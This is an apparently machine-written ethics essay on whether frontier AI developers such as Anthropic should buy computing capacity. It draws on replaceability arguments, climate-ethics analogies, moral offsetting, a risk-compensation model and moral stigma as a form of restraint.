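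Each developer is also likely to believe that D is positive in its own case. If five of them buy capacity for that reason, they cannot all raise their chance of being first, since the chances add up to one. The gains in q largely cancel out while the added risks accumulate. How large D seems also depends on what someone fears. Someone who mainly fears that a rival's leaders will misuse powerful AI will think who wins matters a great deal. Someone who expects that nobody will be able to control such systems in time will think it matters much less, and will want everybody to have longer to prepare.

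### The case against buying

The most direct objection is that a careful developer is still one more competitor. Its products push rivals to release sooner, and its orders help pay for the industry's expansion. The SpaceX lease also gives money to a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than the $2.5 billion operating loss SpaceX's AI segment made in the first quarter of 2026, before the lease began, while it was preparing its next model, Grok 5. The lease made it cheaper for SpaceX to continue this work, although it could have done so without Anthropic's money because it also raised about $75 billion from investors when it went public in June.

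Another objection is that frontier training could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can read that warning and decline to buy shares, but nobody else gets that choice. If the worst happened, people who had never heard of Anthropic would lose as much as its shareholders.

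William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, has proposed principles for such decisions, including that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He doubts that benefits of 1.1 times the costs could ever be enough, and suggests that ten times might be, if the estimates were not themselves wrong by a factor of ten. The purchase in the example above would fail a tenfold standard, because it adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and removes only half a percentage point, when it would need to remove a full one. Saunders also wants independent reviewers to check the case, and wants developers to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for their decisions as circumstances allow.

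Saunders takes the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations all but ruled this out. He thinks that a remaining chance of 1 in 1,000 would probably have been too high. With today's population, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

The lack of individual consent to the risks of frontier training is less of a problem than the lack of any public decision in its place. Driving also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid most of modern life. But legislatures set the rules for driving, most people share the benefits, and insurers compensate the victims. The AI laws in the EU and California do not limit how large a risk of catastrophe a developer may run, and nobody could pay compensation for human extinction.

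The case for buying also requires outsiders to trust the developer's leaders, since the benefits of buying depend on how those leaders use their position. Anthropic has tried to provide some assurance through its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and a trust of financially disinterested people who can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. Thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

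Saunders is sceptical of such arrangements after his time at OpenAI, where a safety group could advise on whether to release a model but the chief executive decided. He thinks people who have spent years building a system cannot be relied on to think critically about its dangers. Musk's change of mind about Anthropic was based on little more than personal impressions. In February he had called the company's AI "misanthropic and evil". After meeting its senior staff, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector" and agreed to the lease. Some of the contracts in the table run into the 2030s, when other people may be in charge.

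### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Much of the case for buying rests on replaceability, the claim that if one developer holds back, another will do what it would have done. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who justifies working on chemical and biological weapons by saying that another scientist would otherwise take the job. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the excuse outright, because refusing does not prevent the weapons if the replacement would do identical work. But he held that side effects also count, including how one person's conduct influences what others do.

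Somebody else would probably have rented the Colossus 1 chips before long. SpaceX wanted tenants, and Axios reported that OpenAI had taken capacity originally meant for Musk in 2024. But the site had been partly idle during a shortage, so another tenant would not have taken the spare capacity immediately. The lease did not add to the world's supply of chips, but it put some existing chips to fuller use sooner.

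It is harder to argue that Anthropic's models are replaceable. If a developer trains a model that no one else could have trained for another six months, it has brought that capability forward by six months. The claim that others would soon have built a comparable model anyway is therefore weakest for the leading developer, and Anthropic's argument for its own influence depends on being at or near the lead.

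The two arguments are hard to combine. If other developers would produce the same models just as soon and just as safely, Anthropic's presence does neither harm nor good. But if its presence makes AI safer, then it affects outcomes, and Anthropic has to answer for the harmful effects too. Both arguments could hold if rivals would replace Anthropic's contribution to capabilities but not its contribution to safety. That may be true, but each half of the claim needs its own evidence, and the existence of rivals supports only the first.

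Some people reject the excuse that others would race anyway, even if it is true. They think it is wrong to kill someone even if another murderer is waiting, and equally wrong to join a race that may end in extinction. Defenders of Anthropic answer that the comparison fails because a careful participant might prevent extinction. The two sides disagree partly about whether a person may weigh such chances at all. One argument for firm rules is that people under commercial pressure tend to weigh the chances in their own favour.

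Glover also dealt with the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Anthropic had about a fifth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributed to five leading developers at the end of 2025. If the danger grows with their combined compute, Anthropic bears about a fifth of the responsibility under Glover's principle, whether or not its share alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

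### Whether one developer has a duty to cut its use

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in climate ethics. In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers a man who drives a gas-guzzling car for pleasure on a Sunday. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that climate change is a grave problem and that governments have a duty to act, but he tests a series of moral principles and finds none that makes the drive wrong. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause climate change, and nobody can trace any flood or heatwave to it. He concludes that people should campaign for better laws, and that the man may still take his drive in the meantime.

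Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) contains an influential answer to arguments of this kind. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so that only every twenty-fifth sale triggers a new order. A customer who buys one chicken will most likely not change how many chickens farmers raise, but there is a 1 in 25 chance that the sale triggers an order for 25 more. The expected effect is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if each sale led directly to an order for one more.

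Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, has objected that real supply chains have slack, so an individual purchase may have a much smaller expected effect than the average suggests. For compute, leakage is one source of slack. With the lower elasticities used earlier, giving up 100,000 new chips reduces production by about 9,000 on average. If chipmakers expand in blocks of a million chips a year, one can think of this as a 0.9 percent chance of preventing a whole block. Kagan's argument still holds in this form, but each chip given up reduces expected production by only about a tenth of a chip.

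A developer may therefore have a duty to cut its own use, but a weaker one than the size of the cut suggests. The duty also depends on which compute the developer gives up. The chips in Colossus 1 already exist, while suppliers have yet to make the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, so the Colossus 1 lease may matter less than the TPU contracts, although it attracted much more attention.

### What changes with five or six large actors

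A Claude subscriber is comparable to the Sunday driver, while Anthropic is much closer to a large national emitter. A single Anthropic contract might determine whether a supplier builds a new plant, so the chance that a buyer of this size triggers an expansion may be far above 0.9 percent.

Sinnott-Armstrong's own argument is a weaker defence of Anthropic than of the driver. He describes five people pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. He says someone who joins them still helps to cause the passenger's death, because that person intends the harm and because the act is unusual. Anthropic doesn't intend a catastrophe, but training a frontier model is far more unusual than going for a drive, because few organisations can do it.

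Because there are only five or six frontier developers, each can also influence the others. If Anthropic cancelled a major contract and gave safety as the reason, OpenAI and Google would know at once, whereas nobody notices when one driver stays at home. Each developer can also block an agreement by refusing to join, or make one easier to reach by joining.

A developer that gives up capacity has to consider whether a more reckless rival will get it. With so few frontier developers, that is a realistic worry, and it counts in favour of buying. The driver has no close equivalent, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the effect of a chip depends on its user.

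A developer can cut the compute it uses to make models more capable without releasing any chips to others, which would avoid some of this problem. Saunders thinks it unrealistic for a leading laboratory to send everyone home, and suggests moving effort from more capable models to products and to making models of fixed capability more reliable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have doubled the compute available to paying customers without any lease by moving two fifths of its research, training and internal compute to them.

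If compute grows fivefold a year, using 60 percent of the planned compute delays a developer by about 3.8 months, or about 2.4 months if algorithms keep improving at their usual rate. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI finding that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a developer that cut this much alone could lose most of its lead over models that anyone can use for free. It might then lose the position from which it hopes to make AI safer, which is a larger sacrifice than the driver's afternoon of pleasure. That is a reason to make smaller cuts or to cut jointly with other developers, though it carries less weight for a developer whose influence has achieved little.

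### Buying while offering to slow down

Anthropic takes a position between the two sides, buying compute while supporting a slowdown that includes its competitors. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Its concern was recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and train their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might make humans more likely to lose control. According to Fortune (2026), a pause would require several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, to "agree to stop under the same conditions". In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause on its own.

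Critics see an inconsistency between the proposal and Anthropic's fundraising. Buntz notes that the proposal followed a $65 billion funding round and a confidential filing to go public. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan in the registration statement, since Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without it. If so, the company is asking shareholders to fund development that it thinks may require a pause.

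A developer can consistently want a rule for everybody while declining to follow it alone. Sinnott-Armstrong's driver campaigns for a law against the Sunday drives he takes himself, and someone who favours higher taxes does not have to send the treasury a voluntary payment. Even if Anthropic were hypocritical, that would not show that a joint slowdown is a bad idea. A developer without much compute would also have little to offer in a negotiation, because its rivals would gain nothing from its promise to stop.

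The comparison with a Sunday drive holds only if buying compute now does not make the rule less likely. A Sunday drive has no effect on whether a climate law passes, but large compute contracts could make a slowdown harder to achieve, both by alarming rivals and by raising what the developer itself would lose. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That exceeds Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year. Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers during a pause in training, but most of its revenue comes from recent models, and it would still owe its minimum payments if customers left.

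Contracts are therefore a practical test of the middle position. A developer that expects to slow down if others agree should want short terms, rights to cancel and capacity it can turn over to customers. Most of the contracts in the table lack an easy exit. The SpaceX lease has one, but *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic’s". The amended terms also moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

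## Whether safety work or carbon credits can offset the harm of using compute

A developer that keeps buying compute may try to make up for the harm by doing some good, such as paying for clean electricity to match what its data centres use or putting part of its compute into safety research. Philosophers call this moral offsetting, and most of their writing on it concerns people who fly and then pay someone to plant trees.

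### How an offset is supposed to work

The best-known defence of carbon offsets is in John Broome's book *Climate Matters* (2012). His lecture on the same argument, *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), distinguishes duties of goodness, which are duties to make the world better, from duties of justice. We owe duties of justice to particular people, who have a right that we carry them out. The duty not to harm people is one of these. A surgeon who kills a hospital visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients does more good than harm, but still wrongs the visitor.

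Broome uses a rough estimate that someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a lifetime, and that this will shorten other people's lives by some months in total. That person could do far more good by giving money to a tuberculosis charity than by spending it on carbon offsets. But Broome argues that the gift would not prevent the harm from the emissions, and that justice requires the emitter not to do that harm. He concludes that someone who removes a tonne of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere for every tonne they emit does no harm through climate change and owes nobody compensation, because they add nothing to the atmosphere overall. He thinks emitters could not succeed by paying compensation instead, because they could never reach all the victims or work out what each is due.

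By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse the danger it creates by pointing to diseases its models may cure. Curing diseases would be good, but it wouldn't satisfy the claim of justice that the people in danger have.

In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Foerster considers offsetting more broadly. In his example, a vegetarian named Jeff works out that a year of eating meat would do as much harm to animals as a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent. Jeff starts eating meat and gives the extra $200. Foerster says the donation offsets the wrongness of eating meat if eating meat without donating would be wrong but doing both is permissible. He also requires that eating meat still does harm, that Jeff could have donated without eating meat, and that he donates to make up for eating meat.

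Under this definition, Broome's perfect carbon offset isn't a moral offset, since no harm remains. Cancelling a harm before it reaches anyone is much easier to defend than balancing a harm to some people against a benefit to others. A developer that claims an offset should therefore say which it is doing.

### What makes an offset valid

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with one that reduces risk. Berkey retells their main example in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* A man goes boating, and his motor releases 100 units of a toxin into the river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. On the same trip, he runs a machine that extracts 100 units. The town's residents face the same risk as if he had stayed at home, so they have little to complain about.

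Suppose someone pollutes one river and extracts the same amount of pollution from another. He endangers one town and protects a different one, and the first town gets nothing in return. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson argue that ordinary carbon offsets are like this. Because weather is chaotic, emitting carbon over the Atlantic and capturing the same amount in the Congo changes which storms occur decades later, saving some people and leaving others worse off.

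Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, answer a similar objection from the philosopher Orri Stefánsson. They compare the emitter to someone who shakes a bag of lottery balls just before a draw that decides who will suffer. Shaking the bag probably changes who loses, but it makes nobody's chances worse. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) also holds that shifting harms need not be unjust. John and colleagues reply with a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. Each civilian's risk may be no higher than before, yet she clearly acts wrongly. Barry and Cullity can accept that, because they claim only that such a pair of acts adds no risk, and an act can be wrong for other reasons.

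An offset must also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened anyway. If the town has already hired the boater to extract 100 units, he can't count that work as an offset for his boating. *Carbon Offsetting* (Baras 2022) gives the more familiar example of a renewable power plant that consumers or a local authority would have paid for anyway.

The case is less clear when the boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units of pollution, and then goes out himself. Barry and Cullity give him no credit, because he has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own. Berkey agrees about this case but thinks the general rule is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units, extracting 100 units costs $100, and Ned will stay at home for $50. If the boater spends $100 on extraction, Ned also pollutes and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If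 the boater instead pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on extraction, it ends up with 1,050. It would be strange to permit only the plan that is worse for the town. Berkey proposes that people who offset should spend at least what full removal would cost, in whatever way reduces the risk most.

An offset also has to match the harm in amount and timing. Baras points out that fossil carbon would have stayed underground for millions of years, while most of the carbon in a tree returns to the air within a century or so. Short delays matter less. Assuming that emissions stay in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years, Barry and Cullity calculate that about a thousandth of the original harm remains if each year's offsets take effect a year late.

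Finally, some wrongs seem impossible to offset. John and colleagues imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety to prevent at least as many deaths. They argue that if a donation that helps strangers can excuse a minor wrong, a larger donation should excuse a slightly worse one, and repeating this step would eventually excuse the arson. To avoid that conclusion, one has to draw an arbitrary line or deny that such donations ever excuse the harm. John and colleagues deny that they do, though they think people who have already emitted greenhouse gases may still have a duty to donate. Even someone who prefers to draw a line would find it hard to argue that a donation could excuse putting everyone's life at risk.

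### Electricity and carbon

A developer's electricity use fits these conditions better than anything else it does. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and engineers can measure emissions fairly well. Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic leases, would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours in a year if it ran constantly at 300 megawatts. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this would produce about 1.05 million tonnes. John and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.26 × 10^−4 additional deaths for each tonne emitted in 2020. At that rate, one year's operation would eventually cause about 240 deaths. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the harm is substantial.

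Buying enough carbon credits to match the year's emissions is cheap. Baras's figures for reputable credits work out at $15 a tonne, or about $16 million in total, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX annually. But he reports that the airline Lufthansa charged €770 a tonne for an immediate reduction and €20 for one that would take effect ten years later. At the higher price, the bill would be about €800 million, or around a twentieth of the annual payment to SpaceX. Berkey thinks credits are cheap largely because so few people buy them, and that an emitter should pay what they would cost if everyone bought them.

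Emissions have grown as companies have built more data centres. Google reported emissions of 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, 51 percent more than in 2019. Its data centres used 27 percent more electricity than in 2023, but the emissions Google attributed to their energy fell by 12 percent, partly because it had contracted for more clean power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and much of their carbon therefore appears in their suppliers' emissions accounts.

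Whether clean-power contracts cancel emissions depends on how one counts. In its 2024 financial year, Microsoft's electricity use caused about 10 million tonnes of emissions based on the grids that supplied it, but less than 0.3 million after accounting for the clean power it had bought. The lower figure is fair if Microsoft's money led someone to build plants that would not otherwise exist. If a developer instead buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers have to get their power elsewhere, perhaps from gas, and emissions leak much as demand for chips does. Timing also matters, since a solar farm can match a data centre's annual use without supplying it at night. Google estimated that clean sources covered about 66 percent of its electricity use in 2024 when matched hour by hour.

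A new wind farm on a distant grid reduces emissions by displacing somebody else's coal or gas, so it is similar to paying Ned to stay at home. By Barry and Cullity's test, it would not offset a developer's own emissions, but carbon removal could. Microsoft signed contracts for about 22 million tonnes of removal in its 2024 financial year, but most of that carbon won't be removed until suppliers deliver on the contracts, which will take many years.

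Carbon credits also do not address local harm. xAI ran gas turbines to power its Memphis site, and people living nearby complained about the pollution, which planting a forest elsewhere would not have reduced.

Several developers promised in 2026 to address another local cost, the effect of data centres on other customers' electricity bills. Microsoft said in January that it would pay rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres. In February Anthropic promised to pay in full for the grid upgrades needed to connect its sites and to cover the price increases they cause. It made these commitments for data centres that partners build for it, and said only that it was exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. In March Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge with similar aims. These payments can compensate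 the right people in amounts that regulators can check, but they don't address carbon emissions.

An earlier proposal was to use less compute. In "Green AI" (2019), Roy Schwartz and colleagues criticised researchers for using ever more compute to get better results, and asked them to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy. They described the compute needed for a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments needed to tune the model. They proposed that researchers report the total FLOP used to produce each result, so that others could compare methods fairly.

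Using less energy avoids any dispute about additionality, provided the developer doesn't use the savings to train a larger model. But efficiency can work against safety, because it lets a developer train more capable models on the same number of chips.

### Safety research as an offset for acceleration

The claim that a developer's safety research makes up for speeding AI development resembles the claim that carbon credits make up for emissions. An offset should protect the people the harm endangers, and safety research does well on this condition. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the same people whichever developer caused it, so research that makes it less likely protects everyone the acceleration endangers. But the research also has to reduce the particular danger that concerns them. Better methods for controlling AI agents do little for someone who mainly fears that a government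 will use obedient AI to stay in power forever.

Additionality is a bigger problem, because safety work only counts as an offset if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Customers don't want a model that deletes their files, so a developer would do some safety work for commercial reasons anyway. Laws in the EU and California already require developers to assess certain risks. Making the developer's own next model safe, like putting a filter on a factory's own chimney, reduces the harm that needs offsetting, so the developer can't also count it as an offset.

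A developer may also claim credit for keeping a more reckless rival out of the lead. This is close to paying Ned to stay at home and then taking his place on the river. Under Barry and Cullity's rule, the developer gets no credit for this, and Berkey objects to people using another person's intended wrongdoing to excuse something that benefits themselves. But he allows a bystander to use force against an attacker, because the bystander acts for the victim's sake. A developer that joined the race purely to protect the public would have a comparable defence. The comparison is weaker for a developer that also expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, though mixed motives alone would not make the protection worthless.

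Nobody has a common unit for comparing the harm of using compute with the benefit of safety work. The boater can compare 100 units of carbon released with 100 units removed, but experts disagree widely about the total risk from AI, let alone how much one research project reduces it. Delay can also matter more for safety work. Removing carbon a year late still prevents most of its damage, because that damage occurs over centuries, whereas a safety method that arrives a year after the dangerous model may not prevent any of the harm.

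Several of the features that Broome says make emissions unjust also apply to frontier training. Developers knowingly impose a risk on people who have not consented, largely for the developers' own benefit. Broome also thinks that harms people impose on one another equally, such as traffic jams, are usually not unjust. This weakens the comparison, because a developer's staff would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. But the staff would have chosen the risk and received far more of the gains, so the exchange is not really equal.

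### Risk compensation

Even effective safety research may not reduce the danger as much as it appears to. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars in this way, although many later studies of other safety measures found little or no risk compensation. The economist Philip Trammell has applied the idea to an AI developer in a simple model.

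Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses a level of capability, C, measured so that each extra unit is worth one unit of value to the developer if no catastrophe happens. Let k be the value it places on surviving without the new AI, and let catastrophe count as zero. If P is the probability of survival, the developer chooses C to maximise

P × (C + k)

A convenient form for the probability is P = e^(−C/S). It equals 1 when C is zero, falls as capability rises, and falls more slowly when there is more safety work. The developer keeps raising C until the proportional gain in value from a little more capability equals the proportional loss in the chance of survival:

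1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is less than k, the developer does best by choosing C = 0 and not building the system. Otherwise the probability of survival is

P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1)

If k is zero, P is about 37 percent however much safety work there is, because the developer uses all the improvement to go further. If k is positive, which is the more natural assumption, more safety work makes survival less likely once S exceeds k. Safety work makes survival more likely only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without the new AI worse than catastrophe.

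Suppose k is 9 and S is 10. The developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. Researchers then double S to 20. The next table shows how the result depends on the developer's response.

| Case | Safety work S | Capability C | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Capability stays the same | 20 | 1 | 4.9% |
| Capability rises by half | 20 | 1.5 | 7.2% |
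| Capability doubles | 20 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Developer chooses freely | 20 | 11 | 42.3% |

If a lack of chips or a legal limit holds the developer to 1.5, it loses about half of the safety gain. At 2 it loses the whole gain, and with no limit it takes on more than four times the original risk. That choice is rational by its own standards, since the expected value rises from 9.05 before the improvement to 11.5 afterwards. Overconfidence increases the risk further. If S were still 10 but the developer believed it was 20, it would also choose C = 11, and the chance of catastrophe would be 67 percent.

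These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The extreme last row depends on each gain in capability adding as much value as the one before. If the gains level off, further safety work eventually reduces the risk. Aviation shows both effects. If aircraft were still as unsafe as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would fly and fewer would die in crashes. But once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer. Developers also take time to respond, so the risk is lower until they do.

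Risk compensation is a particular concern for careful developers, because it only happens when a developer is holding back for the sake of safety. A developer that is already going as fast as it can won't speed up because of safety research, so the research reduces risk as intended. But a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may allow a more capable model as soon as the safeguards improve. That is sensible if the policy sets a low enough level of acceptable risk. The safety research then makes room for extra capability at that level of risk, though, so it can't also count as an offset for the extra capability.

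### When one act has both effects

Some people object that the idea of an offset doesn't apply here, because the benefit and the harm come from the same act. Training with human feedback, for example, makes a model more reliable and also more useful, which may encourage a developer to release it sooner. The developer can't get one effect without the other, so on this view the act should be judged by whether its consequences are acceptable as a whole.

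The definitions of offsetting support this objection. Foerster excludes cases in which the good act is impossible without the bad one, such as stepping on someone's foot because it is the only way to reach five people who need rescue. John and colleagues consider a business traveller who can pay to offset a flight only with money earned on the trip. They doubt that this counts as offsetting and would call it choosing the lesser evil. A developer that pays for its safety research by selling frontier models, or that needs a frontier model to do the research, is in much the same position. It has to show that the whole plan reduces risk, the test that the previous section applied to buying capacity. Even if it does, someone who thinks that benefits to some people cannot justify harm to others might still object.

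However, developers can sometimes do safety work without accelerating AI development. A developer can study how an existing model works without training a larger one, and it can give money or compute to independent researchers. It could do this work and still choose not to train the next model, just as Jeff could donate $200 and remain a vegetarian. So the more easily the research can be done separately, the less it justifies training that model.

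A developer might answer that if it stopped training, it would lose its revenue and best staff and so would not do the research. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictions about one's own conduct can justify an act. Actualists compare what would happen under each choice, so they hold that Jeff may eat meat if he would otherwise keep the $200 instead of donating it. Possibilists consider the best course of action open to him, so they hold that he should give up meat and donate as well. The actualist answer is more persuasive when the developer could not afford the research than when it could but would choose not to pay for it.

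### What a developer would have to show

A developer that claims an offset would need to estimate the net reduction in risk and compare it with the risk it adds. Let R be the reduction its safety work would bring if nobody changed their behaviour, n the share of that work that would not have happened anyway, and c the share of the benefit that risk compensation cancels. With a standing, as before, for the risk that acceleration adds, the offset is large enough only if

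R × n × (1 − c) ≥ a

Suppose the developer's research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but 60 percent of that reduction comes from work that was necessary for its products or required by law, and risk compensation cancels half of the rest. The net reduction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points. If acceleration adds 0.2 points of risk, the developer has offset only half of the harm, even though a reduction of 0.5 points would have been more than enough.

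None of these numbers is easy to establish, but a developer could provide evidence on each. It could estimate how many months sooner the frontier will advance because of its next training run. It could list the safety work that its contracts and the law already require, and exclude that work from its claim. To show that the rest makes a difference, it could publish its methods and report whether rivals adopt them, since a method used by only one company does little to reduce the risk from the others. A promise to spend a certain share of compute on safety would be weak evidence of what that work achieves.

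Evidence on risk compensation would have to come from the developer's plans. The developer could state in advance which capabilities it intends to reach and when, then keep to that schedule even if its safety research succeeds. That research would also have to be finished and tested before the training run whose risk it is meant to offset. Saunders's call for independent reviewers and a wide margin applies here too, because a developer has an incentive to overestimate R and underestimate a.

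## Moral stigma as a way to enforce restraint

A developer breaks no law if it cannot show that its safety work outweighs the risk it adds, but other people can still penalize it through moral stigma. Moral stigma is disapproval strong enough to change how people treat those who do something. Engineers turn down job offers, investors want a higher return, and acquaintances who used to be impressed become cold. Stigma can form without legislation and spread across borders. But nobody controls it, so it may affect the wrong people or persist after the reason for it is gone.

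### How disapproval raises costs

The effect on hiring is the easiest to set out formally. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a model in which a worker accepts a job only if

w ≥ u + e + θ × M

Here w is the wage, u is the value of the worker's best alternative and e is the cost of the effort. M measures how immoral people think the job is, and θ measures how much the worker minds. Stigma raises M, so the employer has to pay more or hire people with a lower θ.

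Suppose 1,000 engineers could do a certain job and a developer needs 300 of them. Their distaste for the work, θ × M, is spread evenly from zero to $500,000 a year. If the developer pays everyone the same, it has to offer an extra $150,000 a year to recruit the 300 who mind the work least. Doubling the stigma doubles this premium. But if 300 of the engineers don't mind the work at all, the developer pays nothing extra, however strongly the other 700 object.

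Real labour markets show a premium of this kind. Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries, then compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. Wages were 7.4 to 14.8 percent higher in industries rated one standard deviation less moral, depending on which industries were included and who rated them. The comparison controls for experience, managerial duties and many other factors, but industries seen as less moral may also be unpleasant in other ways. The researchers therefore also ran a laboratory market in which some participants competed for work giving dishonest advice that deprived UNICEF of a malaria treatment. Wages stayed higher there than in an otherwise identical market for honest advice.

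A premium of this size would be small for a frontier developer. If the developer had 5,000 staff who each cost $500,000 a year, an extra 15 percent would come to $375 million a year, or about nine days of the payments Anthropic agreed in May to make to SpaceX for computing capacity. To restrain a developer, stigma would have to drive away people it couldn't replace by offering higher pay, or deprive its staff of rewards other than money, such as the admiration of other researchers.

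### What a stigma could attach to

Stigmatizing very large training runs would target the danger most closely, and a developer could escape the stigma by not doing them. But outsiders seldom learn how large a run was, and it's hard to stay angry about a FLOP count. Companies are far more visible, and customers and investors can act against them individually. However, stigmatizing a whole company also stigmatizes its safety researchers and employees who do unrelated work, such as those on Google Maps.

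A few executives make the decisions. Individual employees have less power but more to lose from disapproval, and they can leave. Past campaigns against weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels mostly targeted companies, their leaders and politicians, so there is little evidence on what happens when campaigners target researchers.

Stigma could also attach to companies that supply computing power, such as Nvidia or the cloud companies. There are so few of them that it would matter a great deal if one refused to supply a developer. But they also sell the same chips to hospitals and universities, and a supplier that refused one developer could quickly find another customer.

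Whatever the stigma targets, it needs to end when the conduct ends, so that people have a reason to stop. If it lasts for life, they have a reason to stay with the colleagues who still respect them.

### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in a 2023 essay that a moral backlash could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to trigger the backlash, because decades of films have made the public fear intelligent machines.

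In Miller's account, the backlash spreads because people also treat whatever is close to a disapproved activity as tainted. Researchers would leave first, because they are used to prestige and could earn good money in cybersecurity or gaming. Investors would then worry that OpenAI was tainting Microsoft, which owns part of it, and would sell Microsoft's shares until the company cut ties with OpenAI. Banks, landlords and cloud companies would stay away. Laws would become easier to pass, as he thinks they did for chemical weapons after the First World War and for human cloning in the 1990s. Ordinary people would report secret projects.

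One critic answered that weak stigma does little to restrain profitable activities, such as pornography. He thought disapproval would have to be about as strong and universal as it is for incest to hinder AI. Miller replied that a few people with cheap equipment can make pornography, while advanced AI takes large investments, skilled staff and rented computing power. Miller is right that nobody can quietly assemble the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run takes. But this also means that the companies doing frontier training are very rich and can afford whatever costs a moderate stigma adds.

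In 2023 Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but by September 2025 he was calling for one at the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American populist right. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* quotes him describing AI developers "as betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation". When he posted the speech online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), a reader, Kaj Sotala, welcomed the attempt to reach conservatives but thought much of the talk demonised anyone who builds AI. Sotala also asked what would stop liberals from supporting AI simply because conservatives hated it. If only one party shared the stigma, developers could still hire plenty of people who did not.

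### The comparison with tobacco

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made a milder proposal in June 2025. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people to say plainly what they believe about the danger. Soares thought California's Senate Bill 1047 had suffered from timidity, because politicians might wonder why supporters who really feared extinction were asking for annual reports. He added that people can be courageous and still be polite.

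His evidence was the response to a forthcoming book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and praising a book does not show a willingness to shun anyone.

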